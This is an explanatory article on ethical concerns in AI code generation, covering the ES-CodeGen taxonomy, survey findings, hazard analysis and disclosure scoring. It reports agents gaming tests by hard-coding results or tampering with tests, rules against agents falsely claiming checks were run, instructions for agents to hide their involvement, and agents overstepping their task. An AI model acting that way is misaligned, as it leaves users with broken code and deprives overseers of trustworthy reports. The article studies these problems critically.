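# Ethical concerns in code-generation models: what they are, where they arise and how they can be measured

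## How code-generation models are made and which ethical concerns they raise

A code-generation model is a language model that writes or edits computer code. A programmer types a request in plain English, or the start of a program, and the model produces a likely continuation. It can do this because its makers trained it on a vast amount of other people's code, much of it from public websites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share their projects, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, separates specialist models such as StarCoder and Code Llama from general-purpose ones such as the GPT and Claude series.

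A coding agent is a code-generation model that plans steps, runs commands and edits files on its own to finish a task. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the scaffold, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and repeats until the task is done or a limit stops it. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that every one that lets the model act for itself allows it to read, search, edit and execute code. This matters ethically because an agent may delete a file or install third-party software before anyone checks, whereas a suggested line of code does nothing until a person accepts it.

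Most professional programmers now use such tools. In *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, 90% of professional developers used a coding agent at work at least weekly in mid-2026, and 68% did so daily. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (JetBrains, 2026) draws on the same survey of over 15,000 people, who estimated that about 47% of their work code was written entirely by agents. That figure is rough because it rests on self-reports in broad bands, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to 112%.

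The ethical questions concern both how a model is made and what it writes. *Defining Ethically Sourced Code Generation* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest list of them so far, the ES-CodeGen ("ethically sourced code generation") taxonomy, which is based on research papers and a survey of practitioners. The taxonomy divides broad concerns, called dimensions, into specific parts, called aspects. Fair wages, for example, are an aspect of the labour rights dimension.

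### Seven stages, and the people affected at each

Xu and colleagues divide a model's life into seven stages, starting with data collection. At this stage, the model's maker copies code in bulk from public repositories, which store a project's files and usually the history of every change. This affects the code's authors, who may never hear of it. Most open-source code carries a licence that sets out what others may do with it, and there are two main kinds. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, allows nearly any reuse if the reuser keeps the credit. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License, also requires derived works to carry the same terms when someone distributes them. The makers of the Stack, a dataset behind StarCoder and several other models, chose permissively licensed code and let authors opt out. They use the code unless its author objects, whereas an opt-in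 system would require the author's agreement first.

Makers of coding agents collect programming tasks and tests as well as code. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the KwaiKAT team mined pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and merge. The merged change serves as the reference solution, and the tests that came with it are used to check an agent's work. Software rebuilds the project in a sealed environment, where an agent can attempt the same task. The team built over 100,000 of these environments in 12 programming languages. The maintainers of those projects therefore supplied the tasks and the means of checking solutions, in addition to the code.

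Annotation is the work of attaching labels, ratings or descriptions to data. Machines do some of it, but people do much of it, and some of what they read is vile. Xu and colleagues cite a 2023 report in *Time* that Kenyan workers labelled data for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour, and that they found the wellness support of limited use under their workload. Their work was meant to make ChatGPT less toxic and had little to do with programming. But ChatGPT also writes code, so an assessment limited to programming data would miss these workers.

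When cleaning the training data, the model's maker removes duplicates, broken files and, ideally, passwords and personal details. Cleaning can also remove useful information. The KwaiKAT team strip out each project's change history and the metadata of its commits (saved changes) so that an agent in training cannot look up the answer. This is a sensible precaution, but commit metadata also records who wrote what, so anyone who later wants to credit the authors has to find another copy of that record.

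Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. Makers then fine-tune it on smaller, selected material and often reward it for attempts that pass tests. All this takes electricity, and its use affects people with no connection to the model. For OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) quotes the developers' figures of 131 megawatt-hours for the main training run and about 52 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Training also affects the kind of code a model writes. The KwaiKAT team found that some attempts had passed their tests by hard-coding the expected behaviour or tampering with the tests, and it removed these attempts or gave them less weight. Otherwise, users might have received code that only appeared finished.

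Evaluation tests the model, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks. Whoever picks the tasks also decides which failures the tests can reveal. The KwaiKAT team report results on six benchmarks, including at least one of their own. This is not improper, but a buyer who compares models by such scores relies on the seller's choice of tests.

At deployment, the model becomes part of a product, such as a code editor or a company's internal systems. Its price and the countries where it is sold determine who can use it, and the operator decides what an agent may access or change.

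Post-deployment covers everyday use and monitoring, and it affects the most people. Developers have to review and repair the code, and many others depend on the finished software, such as a hospital's patients or a bank's customers, few of whom will know that a model was used to make it. Users also supply training data. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on the prompts, outputs and surrounding code of people with individual plans for Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. Business and enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub does not take private repositories "at rest", but code from a private repository can enter the training data while its owner is working on it with Copilot. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI alongside Copilot as assistants that collect conversations.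 Because data from this last stage is used in the first, an assessment of data collection that covers only public repositories is out of date.

### Six artifacts in which a problem can show

A stage is a period of work. An artifact is a thing that the work uses or leaves behind, and an assessor can examine it. Xu and colleagues name six:

- Training data is the collected code and text, with whatever licences, names and passwords came along.
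- Dependencies are the other software components that a model or tool relies on, including third-party libraries with authors and licences of their own.
- Model metadata, in this taxonomy, includes the learned parameters themselves as well as hyperparameters, the settings that the makers chose for training.
- Documentation includes technical papers and the model card, a short public document that describes a model's purpose, training, limits and test results.
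- Prompts are the instructions that a model receives. They can carry bias or private information.
- Output is the code that comes out.

Prompts now include standing instructions for agents, which many projects keep in files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. These files specify what commands an agent should run and what a proposed change must contain. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) searched 22,854 popular GitHub repositories for them. Anyone assessing an agent's behaviour in a project has to read these files, since a fault may come from the instructions rather than the model.

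The same fault can turn up in several artifacts. Suppose a programmer leaves a password in a public file. It enters the training data, the model memorises it (becomes able to reproduce it nearly word for word), and a stranger later finds it in generated code. Deleting the password from the dataset then doesn't change the parameters of a model already in use. Other problems are also hard to assign to a single category. Xu and colleagues cite Samsung employees who accidentally disclosed company secrets to ChatGPT as an example of an output problem, though the leak began with what the employees typed.

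### Where "ethically sourced" comes from

The term "ethical sourcing" comes from the trade in physical goods. A firm that sources its coffee ethically takes responsibility for how its suppliers behave, back to the farm, and judges itself on its effects on people and the planet as well as on profit. A buyer cannot tell from the coffee itself whether child labour was used to produce it, so the assurance has to come from a record of where the beans have been. Similarly, a sorting function runs equally well whether or not its author agreed to its use, so running it cannot reveal whether they did.

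Xu and colleagues took individual aspects from other industries. "Legal employment" is based on reports of child labour in the supply chains of brands such as Nike, and "community development" on Starbucks' work with coffee-growing communities. "Contamination" comes from halal certification, which requires food producers to buy from certified suppliers and keep other ingredients away. The preference for opt-in consent draws on stem cell donation and has a parallel in voice recording. The researchers dropped some concerns, such as animal welfare and biodiversity, which they judged inapplicable to code.

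The comparison with coffee has limits. A coffee grower, even a badly treated one, sells the beans and knows that they are gone. A programmer whose code is used for training still has the code, has usually received nothing for it, and may be one of millions of suppliers, many of whom left no contact details. After training, the model's maker also cannot simply return one programmer's contribution the way a roaster could return a sack of beans.

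Companies' claims of ethical sourcing have been disputed in generative AI as well as in the coffee trade. Starbucks' packaging states that the company is "committed to 100% ethical coffee sourcing". In January 2024 the National Consumers League, an American advocacy group, sued over that claim, citing media reports of abuses on supplying farms, and Starbucks promised to defend itself (Claims Journal, *Starbucks Sued by Consumer Group*, 2024). A court has allowed the case to proceed, according to the League's *Legal Victory for Consumers*. Starbucks also faces a second suit in Seattle, where it has argued that customers cannot sue merely because its certification standards disappoint them (Riley, *Starbucks Roasts Consumers' Suit Doubting Ethical Sourcing*, 2026). In generative AI, Adobe presented its image generator Firefly as the product of legal and ethical sources only, but Bloomberg then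 reported that about 5% of the training images came from another image generator.

### The taxonomy in full

The taxonomy groups its 11 dimensions into three areas: source (the model and its data), society and environment.

| Area | Dimension | Aspect | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Subject rights | Informed consent (opt-in) | People know how the makers will use their code or data, and agree first |
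| Source | Subject rights | Privacy and security | Inputs and outputs contain no private or confidential information |
| Source | Equity | Diversity | The makers consider varied perspectives, for example from different regions |
| Source | Equity | Fairness | Inputs and outputs are free from bias |
| Source | Equity | Representativeness | Different groups have proportional coverage |
| Source | Access | Accessibility | People can obtain the model and its materials on suitable terms |
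| Source | Accountability | Transparency | Outsiders can see the inputs and how the makers worked |
| Source | Intellectual property rights | Source acknowledgement | Authors receive credit |
| Source | Intellectual property rights | Licensing | The use of each input complies with its licence |
| Source | Intellectual property rights | Generation distinctiveness | Generated code differs enough from the code behind it |
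| Source | Integrity | Contamination | The makers verify inputs and keep improper material out |
| Source | Code quality | Accuracy | The generated code is correct |
| Society | Social responsibility | Community development | Communities that contribute to the model, or feel its effects, also benefit |
| Society | Social acceptability | Philosophy and religion | The makers respect religious beliefs, practices and sensitivities |
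| Society | Social acceptability | Culture | The makers consider diverse cultural identities and values |
| Society | Labour rights | Fair wages | Workers receive fair pay, and so do authors of training data |
| Society | Labour rights | Working conditions | The work is safe for body and mind |
| Society | Labour rights | Legal employment | Nobody illegally exploits the labour of vulnerable people |
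| Environment | Sustainability | Energy consumption | The makers consider the energy and resources they use |
| Environment | Sustainability | Emissions and pollution | The makers consider carbon emissions and other pollution |

In the taxonomy, "contamination" means unverified or improper material among the inputs. Engineers who test models use the same word for test questions that have leaked into the training data. Xu and colleagues at first left out "accuracy" as a technical matter rather than an ethical one, but added it when practitioners brought it up. One practitioner complained of code that seems correct but is faulty and wastes developers' time.

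The aspects can also conflict. For example, publishing an entire training set would greatly improve transparency but would also expose any personal data in it.

### Proxies: what an assessor can count

Almost none of these aspects has a unit of measurement, so an assessor has to use a proxy, something countable that stands in for an ethical quality that can't be measured directly. In licensing, for example, the quality is whether a maker respects the terms that authors set. An assessor could measure the maker's practice by counting the files in the training data under copyleft licences whose terms the maker has ignored. They could measure the model's output by having it generate a thousand programs and counting those that closely match existing copyleft code. Or they could measure what the maker says by noting whether its documents identify the licences and link to a list that an outsider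 can check.

A maker can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. One that trained on copyleft code, blocked close copies from the output and published nothing would do badly on the first and third counts but well on the second. If it published a detailed description of what it did, it would also do well on the third, but its treatment of the code's authors would be the same.

Each kind of proxy has limits. Measuring a practice requires the data or the company's records, which makers often keep private. Output tests require only access to the model, but they catch only the faults that the chosen prompts happen to trigger. Statements are the easiest to collect, but they are also the most likely to be mistaken for conduct. Xu and colleagues, who audited published documents for *ES-Trace*, state that their scores rate disclosure and not the underlying practice. None of the 26 model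 cards in that audit contained any evidence on fair wages. The workers may have earned too little, or they may have earned a decent wage that nobody documented. Examining the generated code cannot resolve this, because code does not show what labellers were paid.

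## Choosing which concerns to examine at which stage

Checking 20 aspects at seven stages would mean 140 checks, and few assessors have the time or access to do them all. The ES-CodeGen taxonomy includes a table that seems to help them choose, because it shows which stages practitioners thought each dimension applied to. How far assessors can rely on the table depends on where the dimensions came from and whom the researchers asked.

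### How the researchers built the taxonomy

*What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (2026), the published version of the taxonomy paper by Xu, Li and colleagues, describes two literature searches and a survey. The researchers first searched Google Scholar for "ethically sourced", which returned about 112,000 results, and read the top 100. They kept 45 of these, from fields as varied as medicine, religion and economics. No new dimension appeared after the 51st paper, which is a fair reason to stop reading, though that finding depends on Google's ranking as well as on the literature.

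They then searched four databases for work on code generation. In three of them, combining "ethically sourced" and its synonyms with terms for AI and code generation returned no results, so they accepted any word beginning with "ethic", "responsibl" or "sustainabl". This produced 194 distinct papers, of which 17 were relevant. They checked another 509 papers by following citations to and from those 17, and kept nine more. In all, they examined 803 papers and kept 71.

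Almost two-thirds of the literature behind the taxonomy came from the general search, and some aspects are supported only by sources from that search. None of the papers on code generation that Xu and colleagues cite deals with contamination, community development or legal employment, and only one covers fair wages and working conditions. Child labour in data annotation would still be serious, but the review contains no evidence that it occurs.

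Two of the researchers sorted excerpts from the papers into dimensions and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. If p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the chance rate, kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c). Suppose two coders each attach a label to one excerpt in ten at random. They will agree on 82% of excerpts, mostly because both left the label off. An observed agreement of 93% would therefore give a kappa of only about 0.61.

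The two researchers' kappa was 0.62 on the first tenth of the excerpts and rose to 0.91 on the rest after they met to refine the definitions. This very good agreement shows that two people who have discussed the definitions can apply them in the same way, but not that the definitions divide the subject well. Two assessors who have only the one-line published definitions would probably have a kappa closer to 0.62, so they would benefit from comparing their judgements on a small sample before splitting the work.

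The survey drew 32 valid responses, from 21 researchers, five software developers, four students and two AI engineers. Six respondents had asked the makers of the Stack to remove their code. They were among 50 such people invited, a response rate of 12%, compared with 3.3% for the earlier invitations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. They also invited people whose papers were included in their review, who may have judged dimensions drawn from their own work. No respondent gave data annotation as their occupation, so the answers about labour rights came from people who do other jobs.

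A few respondents were enough to change the taxonomy. Before showing anyone the dimensions, the researchers asked respondents to define ethically sourced code generation in their own words. Six people mentioned code quality, which became a new dimension. Three mentioned paying the people who wrote the training data, which the researchers added to fair wages. Of the six respondents who had opted out of the Stack, three wanted opt-in consent, so the researchers rewrote the consent aspect. Asking before showing the list was good practice, and it worked, but a different 32 people might well have produced a somewhat different list.

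### What the stage map can and cannot tell an assessor

For each dimension, respondents could tick any number of stages, or "all of the above". The table shows how many of the 32 respondents chose each option, calculated from the published percentages.

| Dimension | Data collection | Annotation | Cleaning | Training | Evaluation | Deployment | Post-deployment | "All of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
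| Subject rights | 21 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Equity | 16 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Access | 13 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Accountability | 15 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 13 |
| Intellectual property rights | 21 | 15 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Integrity | 18 | 12 | 15 | 11 | 14 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Social responsibility | 16 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
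| Social acceptability | 16 | 17 | 16 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Labour rights | 13 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 16 |
| Sustainability | 11 | 9 | 7 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 18 |
| Average share | 50.0% | 40.3% | 36.3% | 35.0% | 37.2% | 31.3% | 28.1% | 39.4% |

As one would expect, respondents most often ticked data collection for subject rights and intellectual property, annotation for labour rights, training for sustainability, and deployment for access. On average, half the respondents ticked data collection and 28.1% ticked post-deployment.

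Smaller differences mean little. Each of the 32 respondents accounts for 3.1 percentage points, and deployment leads data collection in the access row by only two people. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 points for a result of 50%, and this sample was not random.

The last column, "all of the above", causes a subtler problem because it overlaps with the others. In the sustainability row, 18 of the 32 people ticked it and 15 ticked training, so at least one person ticked both. An assessor therefore can't add the two figures to get a total for a stage, but can't ignore the last column either. Eleven people (34.4%) ticked post-deployment by name, but between 18 and 29 thought sustainability applied there.

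The map has no row for code quality because that concern was added to the taxonomy only after the survey. The map therefore does not show when to check for faulty code, which many buyers will want to know first.

More fundamentally, the map records opinions about where a concern applies, which may not match where people expect harm. When Xu and colleagues asked the same question about the six artifacts, only five people named the model's output as relevant to intellectual property, and another 12 ticked "all of the above". Yet when asked about consequences, 29 of the 32 chose lawsuits against users over copyrighted code that a model had generated, so most evidently did think that output mattered. Prompts came last among the artifacts, averaging 19.7%, although standing instructions in files such as AGENTS.md now steer much of what agents do. The survey also came before GitHub's decision to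 train on individual Copilot users' prompts and code, which makes subject rights matter much more after deployment than eight ticks suggest. The map is a useful reminder of stages to consider, but a low figure in it doesn't justify skipping a stage.

### Consequences, forgotten dimensions and acceptable costs

The question about consequences offered nine options. Lawsuits against users received the most votes, followed by lawsuits against model developers and security risks from misused personal data or missing consent, with 28 votes each. Exclusion of people by cost or limited access received the fewest, with 15.

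Respondents raised different concerns in an open question they answered before seeing the list. Five wrote about the exploitation of open-source developers, four about low-quality code and three about monopoly. Three feared damage to open-source communities, for instance because projects would close their code to avoid scraping. These totals are lower than those from the list partly because ticking a box is easier than thinking of an answer. But none of the nine options on the list concerned the treatment of programmers or data workers, which partly explains why lawsuits came out ahead.

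At the end, respondents said which dimensions they had ignored before taking the survey. Eighteen named social acceptability, 15 named social responsibility and 15 named labour rights. The neglect of social acceptability is consistent with its ratings, as only 40.6% called it relevant or very relevant, the lowest figure for any dimension. Labour rights, however, was not among the three lowest-rated dimensions. Respondents had not thought of it, but agreed that it belonged once they were asked. A team that chooses its scope by brainstorming is likely to overlook it too, and published documents are unlikely to correct the omission. In their later audit, Xu and colleagues found no evidence on working conditions for 22 of 26 models, even after following up the documents that the model cards referred to.

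Respondents also ranked the trade-offs they might make for an ethically sourced model. They considered loss of accuracy the most important, ahead of slower responses, contamination and financial cost, and data preparation time the least important. Nine people (28.1%) would accept a loss of accuracy of up to 10%, and five (15.6%) would accept none. Xu and colleagues summarise this as most participants accepting up to 10%, but nine out of 32 is not a majority. They also name no benchmark, although the significance of a 10% loss depends on how hard the test is. Nobody ruled out extra time for preparing data, which is useful to know because much of the work of checking licences and removing personal details is data preparation.

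Seventeen people would tolerate automatically generated content in the training data and 11 would tolerate submissions by bots, while ten would accept no contamination of any kind. Tolerating bots seems ethically sensible, since a bot has no rights in its text, but bot submissions can still do damage. *Pitfalls in Language Models for Code Intelligence* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also sorts problems by stage, but its subject is reliability. At annotation, for example, its concern is whether the labels are correct, while the taxonomy's is whether the labellers received fair pay. One of the 67 studies it covers is an experiment on models that write commit messages, the short notes attached to saved changes. The models scored 42.4% on a measure of similarity to reference messages when the data included bot-written and trivial messages, but only 26.2% once the researchers removed them, so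 the noise had made the models look much better than they were.

### Faults in the categories

Some of the taxonomy's categories overlap. For example, the survey lists data with incompatible licences among its dependencies as one of six types of contamination, but this is also a licensing problem. An assessor who tallies findings by aspect would count it twice.

Other categories are too broad. Code quality, for example, has to cover both faulty code and a case that Xu and colleagues cite, in which generated source code contained a bomb-making tutorial. That code may be accurate. The problem is how someone could use it, and the taxonomy has no aspect for misuse. The aspects are also unevenly distributed. Labour rights has three and code quality has one, so a plain average over the 20 gives labour rights three times the weight of code quality, which may be justified but which nobody has argued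 for.

In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents. They point out that when principles on any list conflict, the person applying them still has to decide which takes precedence. They also argue that many ethical choices look like implementation details. An agent that adds a feature to a program also determines how long the feature keeps users' data, whether personal details go into the logs and whether blind people can use the new page with a screen reader. A developer may approve the change without anyone having made those choices deliberately. An assessor working through the rows of a taxonomy seems unlikely to be prompted to look for this.

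### Starting from harm, from evidence or from the agent's instructions

OpenAI took a different approach with Codex, an early code-generation model it had trained on public GitHub code. In 2021, it published findings from a hazard analysis. Engineers normally use this method for safety-critical systems, starting from what could go wrong and working back to causes. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method used for Codex.

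The team first tested what Codex could do, since a model can hardly cause harm that is beyond its abilities. They then listed hazards from six kinds of source, including the model's applications, the product's design, the law and economic effects. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combined rating determines the response. A hazard rated 2B (critical and probable) requires stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately, while one rated 4E needs no review. Finally, the team proposed controls, rated each hazard again assuming the controls were in place, and named a way to verify the controls.

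One hazard was that Codex tended to add more bugs when a programmer's code already contained some. The team rated this 2B. They expected security scanners, training against bad suggestions and clearer documentation to lower it to 2C, a rating that senior managers may accept or reject. They rated the building of weapons or aerospace systems 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could manage only small, tightly specified tasks and struggled with problems involving four or more interdependent variables. Agents now work across whole repositories, so the E rating can't be assumed to hold for current models. All the ratings rest on judgement, because the team had little quantitative data on how often things went wrong.

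This method covers several concerns that the taxonomy leaves out, including misuse, the loss of programming jobs, and over-reliance, where developers trust the output so much that they miss faults they would have found by hand. In the taxonomy survey, two people mentioned reliance on models and one mentioned unemployment, but neither became an aspect. However, OpenAI's published list of hazards, a selection made to save space, describes licensed code as a source of legal liability for makers and users rather than as a wrong to its author, and omits annotators' pay.

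The "holistic audit" that Ma, Song and colleagues (2023) present in *The "Code" of Ethics* covers only accountability. They ask whether a given piece of code was in a model's training data, whether a person or a model wrote it, and which model. A court or a university might need this kind of evidence, but the taxonomy has no aspect for telling machine-written code from human work. The researchers argue that nobody can reliably trace a single snippet to one model, but their test of whether a particular model wrote a set of snippets becomes highly reliable with about 30 from the same source. Such an audit can support a complaint about consent or licensing, but it does not cover wages, energy or whether the code works.

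A fourth way is to look at the instructions programmers give their agents. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared 40,079 agent configuration files from 8,893 GitHub repositories with Australia's eight AI ethics principles. Two language models flagged relevant passages, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They estimate that about 85% of the flagged files were relevant and that the models found about 89% of the relevant files.

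At least one statement related to ethics appeared in 39.4% of the files. Accountability appeared in 20.6%, transparency in 16.0%, privacy in 15.1%, fairness in only 5.6%, and human, social and environmental wellbeing in 0.6%. These figures probably overstate ethical intent, because the researchers matched the files' content, not their writers' motives. For example, a rule against saving passwords in the code counts as privacy even if its writer was thinking only of good engineering.

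The researchers then read 702 samples closely. Of these, 57% named developers, maintainers or community members as the people concerned, and 20% named end users or society. The rules in the 93 files on fairness dealt with translation and accessibility, such as alternative text for images, and none of the files mentioned discrimination or bias. Of the 95 files on accountability, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, but 15 required a person to review the output. Six of the 15 files on crediting AI contained instructions for the agent to remove signs of its involvement.

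Programmers use these files to set rules for their own workplace, and some of the rules address harms that neither the taxonomy nor the Codex analysis picks out. One project limits agents to ten proposed changes per day per operator so that volunteer reviewers can keep up. Others forbid an agent to weaken a test so that its code passes, or to claim that it has run a check when it has not. Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the rules. Nearly all the rules they found are prose. Hooks (scripts that run automatically and can block an action), settings and tool-connection files made up only 1.4% of the files with ethical content, although the models may have missed restrictions written as code.

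*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by agents in code generation, file management and system tasks, lists corrupted code, disrupted computer environments and wasted computing power among the consequences. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), one AI engineer in the public sector described related problems, including redundant actions, actions nobody could explain or trace, and too much or too little reliance on agents. The taxonomy doesn't cover an agent that deletes the wrong folder, because its integrity dimension covers only the inputs and its accuracy aspect covers only the code.

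### A procedure for choosing the scope

Since each approach leaves gaps, an assessor does best to combine them:

1. Write down the decision that the assessment should inform, and what evidence is within reach: the training data, contracts, parameters and logs, or only documents and output.
2. Go through all 20 aspects and ask at which stages each could go wrong in this system. Drop an aspect only for a reason that a colleague could dispute, and write that reason down.
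3. Add the harms in use that the taxonomy lacks: misuse, over-reliance, lost jobs and, for agents, actions beyond the task.
4. Rate each concern for severity and probability. Two people should rate a sample separately and compare results before going on.
5. Mark whether the assessor can test each concern, can only ask about it or has no way to find out. Concerns of the last kind stay on the list as unknown.
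6. Name the events that will reopen the assessment.

A firm considering a closed coding agent, whose parameters and training data the seller keeps private, has to decide whether to buy it and what it may access. The firm can ask the seller in writing about consent, annotators' wages and the energy used in training. It records any unanswered questions as unknowns and may prefer a competitor who does answer. It can test the agent's output for errors, copied code and leaked secrets. Most importantly, the firm controls the agent's permissions, so over-reliance and unapproved actions belong near the top of its list of concerns, even though neither is in the taxonomy.

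For permissions, the firm can use the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which was designed for organisations. It distinguishes four kinds of deployment: autocomplete, an agent that edits files with approval, one that works alone for half an hour or more and may skip approvals, and one connected to live systems. The assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, such as whether its actions are reversible and how sensitive its data is. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, whatever its other scores.

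That rule is sound, but the tiers separate products poorly. Plain autocomplete counts as medium risk, and an agent with access to live systems will usually be high. The scores also depend on who gives them. In their worked example, Liu and colleagues give purchasing and payment agents the lowest score for authority to act, although their rubric gives full authority over transactions the highest. The firm will learn more from seeing which dimensions scored 3 than from the overall tier, and it can then work on changing those. For instance, taking away the agent's password to the live database lowers the risk more surely than instructing it to be careful.

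The firm should then require approval before irreversible actions and a review of the output afterwards, since the configuration study suggests that teams often require only the approval. Cheong and colleagues also advise deciding which choices the agent must refer to a person, keeping its changes small enough to review, backing written instructions with automatic checks, watching for altered tests and recording who approved what. The firm should reopen the assessment whenever it adopts a new model version, connects the agent to another system or gives it wider access to data.

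A laboratory that plans to release open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, holds the training data, the contracts with annotation firms and the records of its computing, so it has little excuse for marking consent, wages or energy as unknown. If it has built on another developer's model, it also needs to include the earlier stages of that model, which are easy to overlook. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, five of the six instruction-following models that declared their datasets listed only the data from the later rounds of training.

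OpenAI limited how fast people could use Codex and blocked some completions, but these controls work only while the developer runs the model on its own machines. In the weapons example, such limits lowered the severity from catastrophic to major. A laboratory that gives the parameters away must rate the hazard without them. It also cannot remove a memorised password, or the work of an author who objects later, from copies that people have already downloaded. The laboratory therefore has to examine misuse, privacy and consent before release, but it can fill a gap in the documentation later if necessary.

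Outsiders can also check more when a model's weights are open. Ma and colleagues' test for training data requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a piece of code. Closed services often withhold these, but anyone can calculate them from open weights, so the laboratory would be wise to run the test first. The laboratory cannot assess how other people will deploy the model, with what permissions and under whose supervision, and its documents should state plainly that this assessment is left to them. Each new size or version needs its own assessment. The paper on StarCoder2, for example, reports carbon emissions for the models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but not for the 15-billion-parameter model.

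## Reading and scoring what developers disclose

The easiest evidence to get about a model is what its developer has already published. ES-Trace, which Xu and colleagues released in October 2026, turns such documents into scores on all 20 aspects of the taxonomy. They tried it on 26 models from 10 publishers, using 77 documents. Fifteen of the models specialise in code, and the other 11 are general-purpose models that also write code.

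### Finding the documents

Most searches start at the model card. On Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets, a card consists of ordinary text and some metadata, meaning labelled fields that software can read. Cards are often thin. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of 61,665 of them in which only 16.8% had a section on ethics. ES-Trace therefore also collects technical papers, dataset cards, GitHub repositories and organisation cards, which describe the publisher. It sorts them into four scopes, each wider than the last:

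- L0 is the model card alone.
- L1 adds the publisher's own documents that the card's metadata points to, typically a technical paper.
- L2 adds the publisher's own documents that the card links to in its text.
- L3 adds documents by other organisations, such as the card of a dataset that another company made.

The method follows links only one step. An assessor who reports "no evidence found" should state how far the search went, because the phrase means little if the search stopped at the card.

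Some tools automate part of this search. A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, and an AI bill of materials does the same for a model, its datasets and their origins. The tools that generate these lists mostly read the model card and don't open the documents it refers to. One, from the security project OWASP, correctly identified the technical paper for OLMo 2 but marked the model's energy use as missing, although the paper gives a figure. Hugging Face also has a metadata field for carbon emissions, but none of the 26 cards includes it. An assessor can conclude from an empty field only that nobody entered the information there, but can still use the list as an inventory of documents to read.

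### Five questions and a score

For each document and each aspect, a language model (Google's Gemma 4 31B) answers five yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the document mention the aspect at all?
2. Does it contain more than an assertion that the aspect exists or that someone considered it?
3. Does it specify an object, a process or a party, rather than speaking generally?
4. Could an outsider identify that object, process or party?
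5. Does it offer something to verify, such as a link, an identifier, a figure or a named document?

The score is the number of yeses before the first no. If q1 to q5 equal 1 for yes and 0 for no, then:

score = q1 + q1q2 + q1q2q3 + q1q2q3q4 + q1q2q3q4q5

A document with the answers yes, yes, no, yes, yes scores 2, because yeses after the first no don't count. A precise number therefore adds little to the score if nobody can tell what it describes.

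On licensing, for example, a developer that says only "We respect open-source licences" would score about 1. Adding that it removed code with unsuitable licences might raise the score to 2, and describing the filter would raise it to 3. Naming the detection tool and the accepted licences would raise it to 4, and linking to the list of remaining files would raise it to 5. These steps are approximate because the last three questions are worded differently for each aspect.

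Gemma has to quote a passage for every yes answer, and a script confirmed that all 2,589 quotations occur in their sources. Further automatic checks look for evidence that doesn't support the answer, such as a supposedly verifiable claim that contains nothing to verify. These checks changed the score for six of 1,447 pairs of document and aspect. Assessors who score by hand would benefit from the same quotation rule, because a colleague can argue with a quoted sentence far more easily than with a score alone.

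A model's score for an aspect is the highest that any document within the scope received. This is fair to a developer who puts the energy figures in a paper and leaves them off the model card, but it also hides discrepancies between documents. The card for Code Llama 34B, one of Meta's code models, gives 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training nine models, while the technical paper, which Meta updated after a later release, gives 228.55 tonnes for twelve. Both figures may be right, but someone who sees only the top score would not know that there were two.

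### What the documents contained

When only model cards were scored, the mean was 1.77 out of 5, and 55% of the combinations of model and aspect had no evidence. The mean rose to 2.58 at L1, 2.71 at L2 and 2.82 at L3, though 34% of combinations still had no evidence at L3. Most of the gain came from documents that the metadata pointed to. Software can find these documents without help, so there is little reason to score the card alone.

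The table shows selected aspects. The last two columns count models at the widest scope, out of 26 (24 for transparency, because Gemma returned no answer for two models).

| Aspect | Mean, card only | Mean, all linked documents | Models with no evidence | Models scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 4.79 | 4.96 | 0 | 23 |
| Accuracy | 3.65 | 4.88 | 0 | 24 |
| Accessibility | 4.15 | 4.65 | 0 | 22 |
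| Energy consumption | 2.58 | 3.96 | 3 | 15 |
| Licensing | 3.54 | 3.69 | 0 | 7 |
| Privacy and security | 0.77 | 2.58 | 8 | 9 |
| Contamination | 0.50 | 2.46 | 11 | 6 |
| Emissions and pollution | 0.19 | 1.35 | 19 | 7 |
| Informed consent | 0.50 | 1.08 | 20 | 4 |
| Fair wages | 0.00 | 1.04 | 19 | 3 |
| Working conditions | 0.15 | 0.54 | 22 | 2 |

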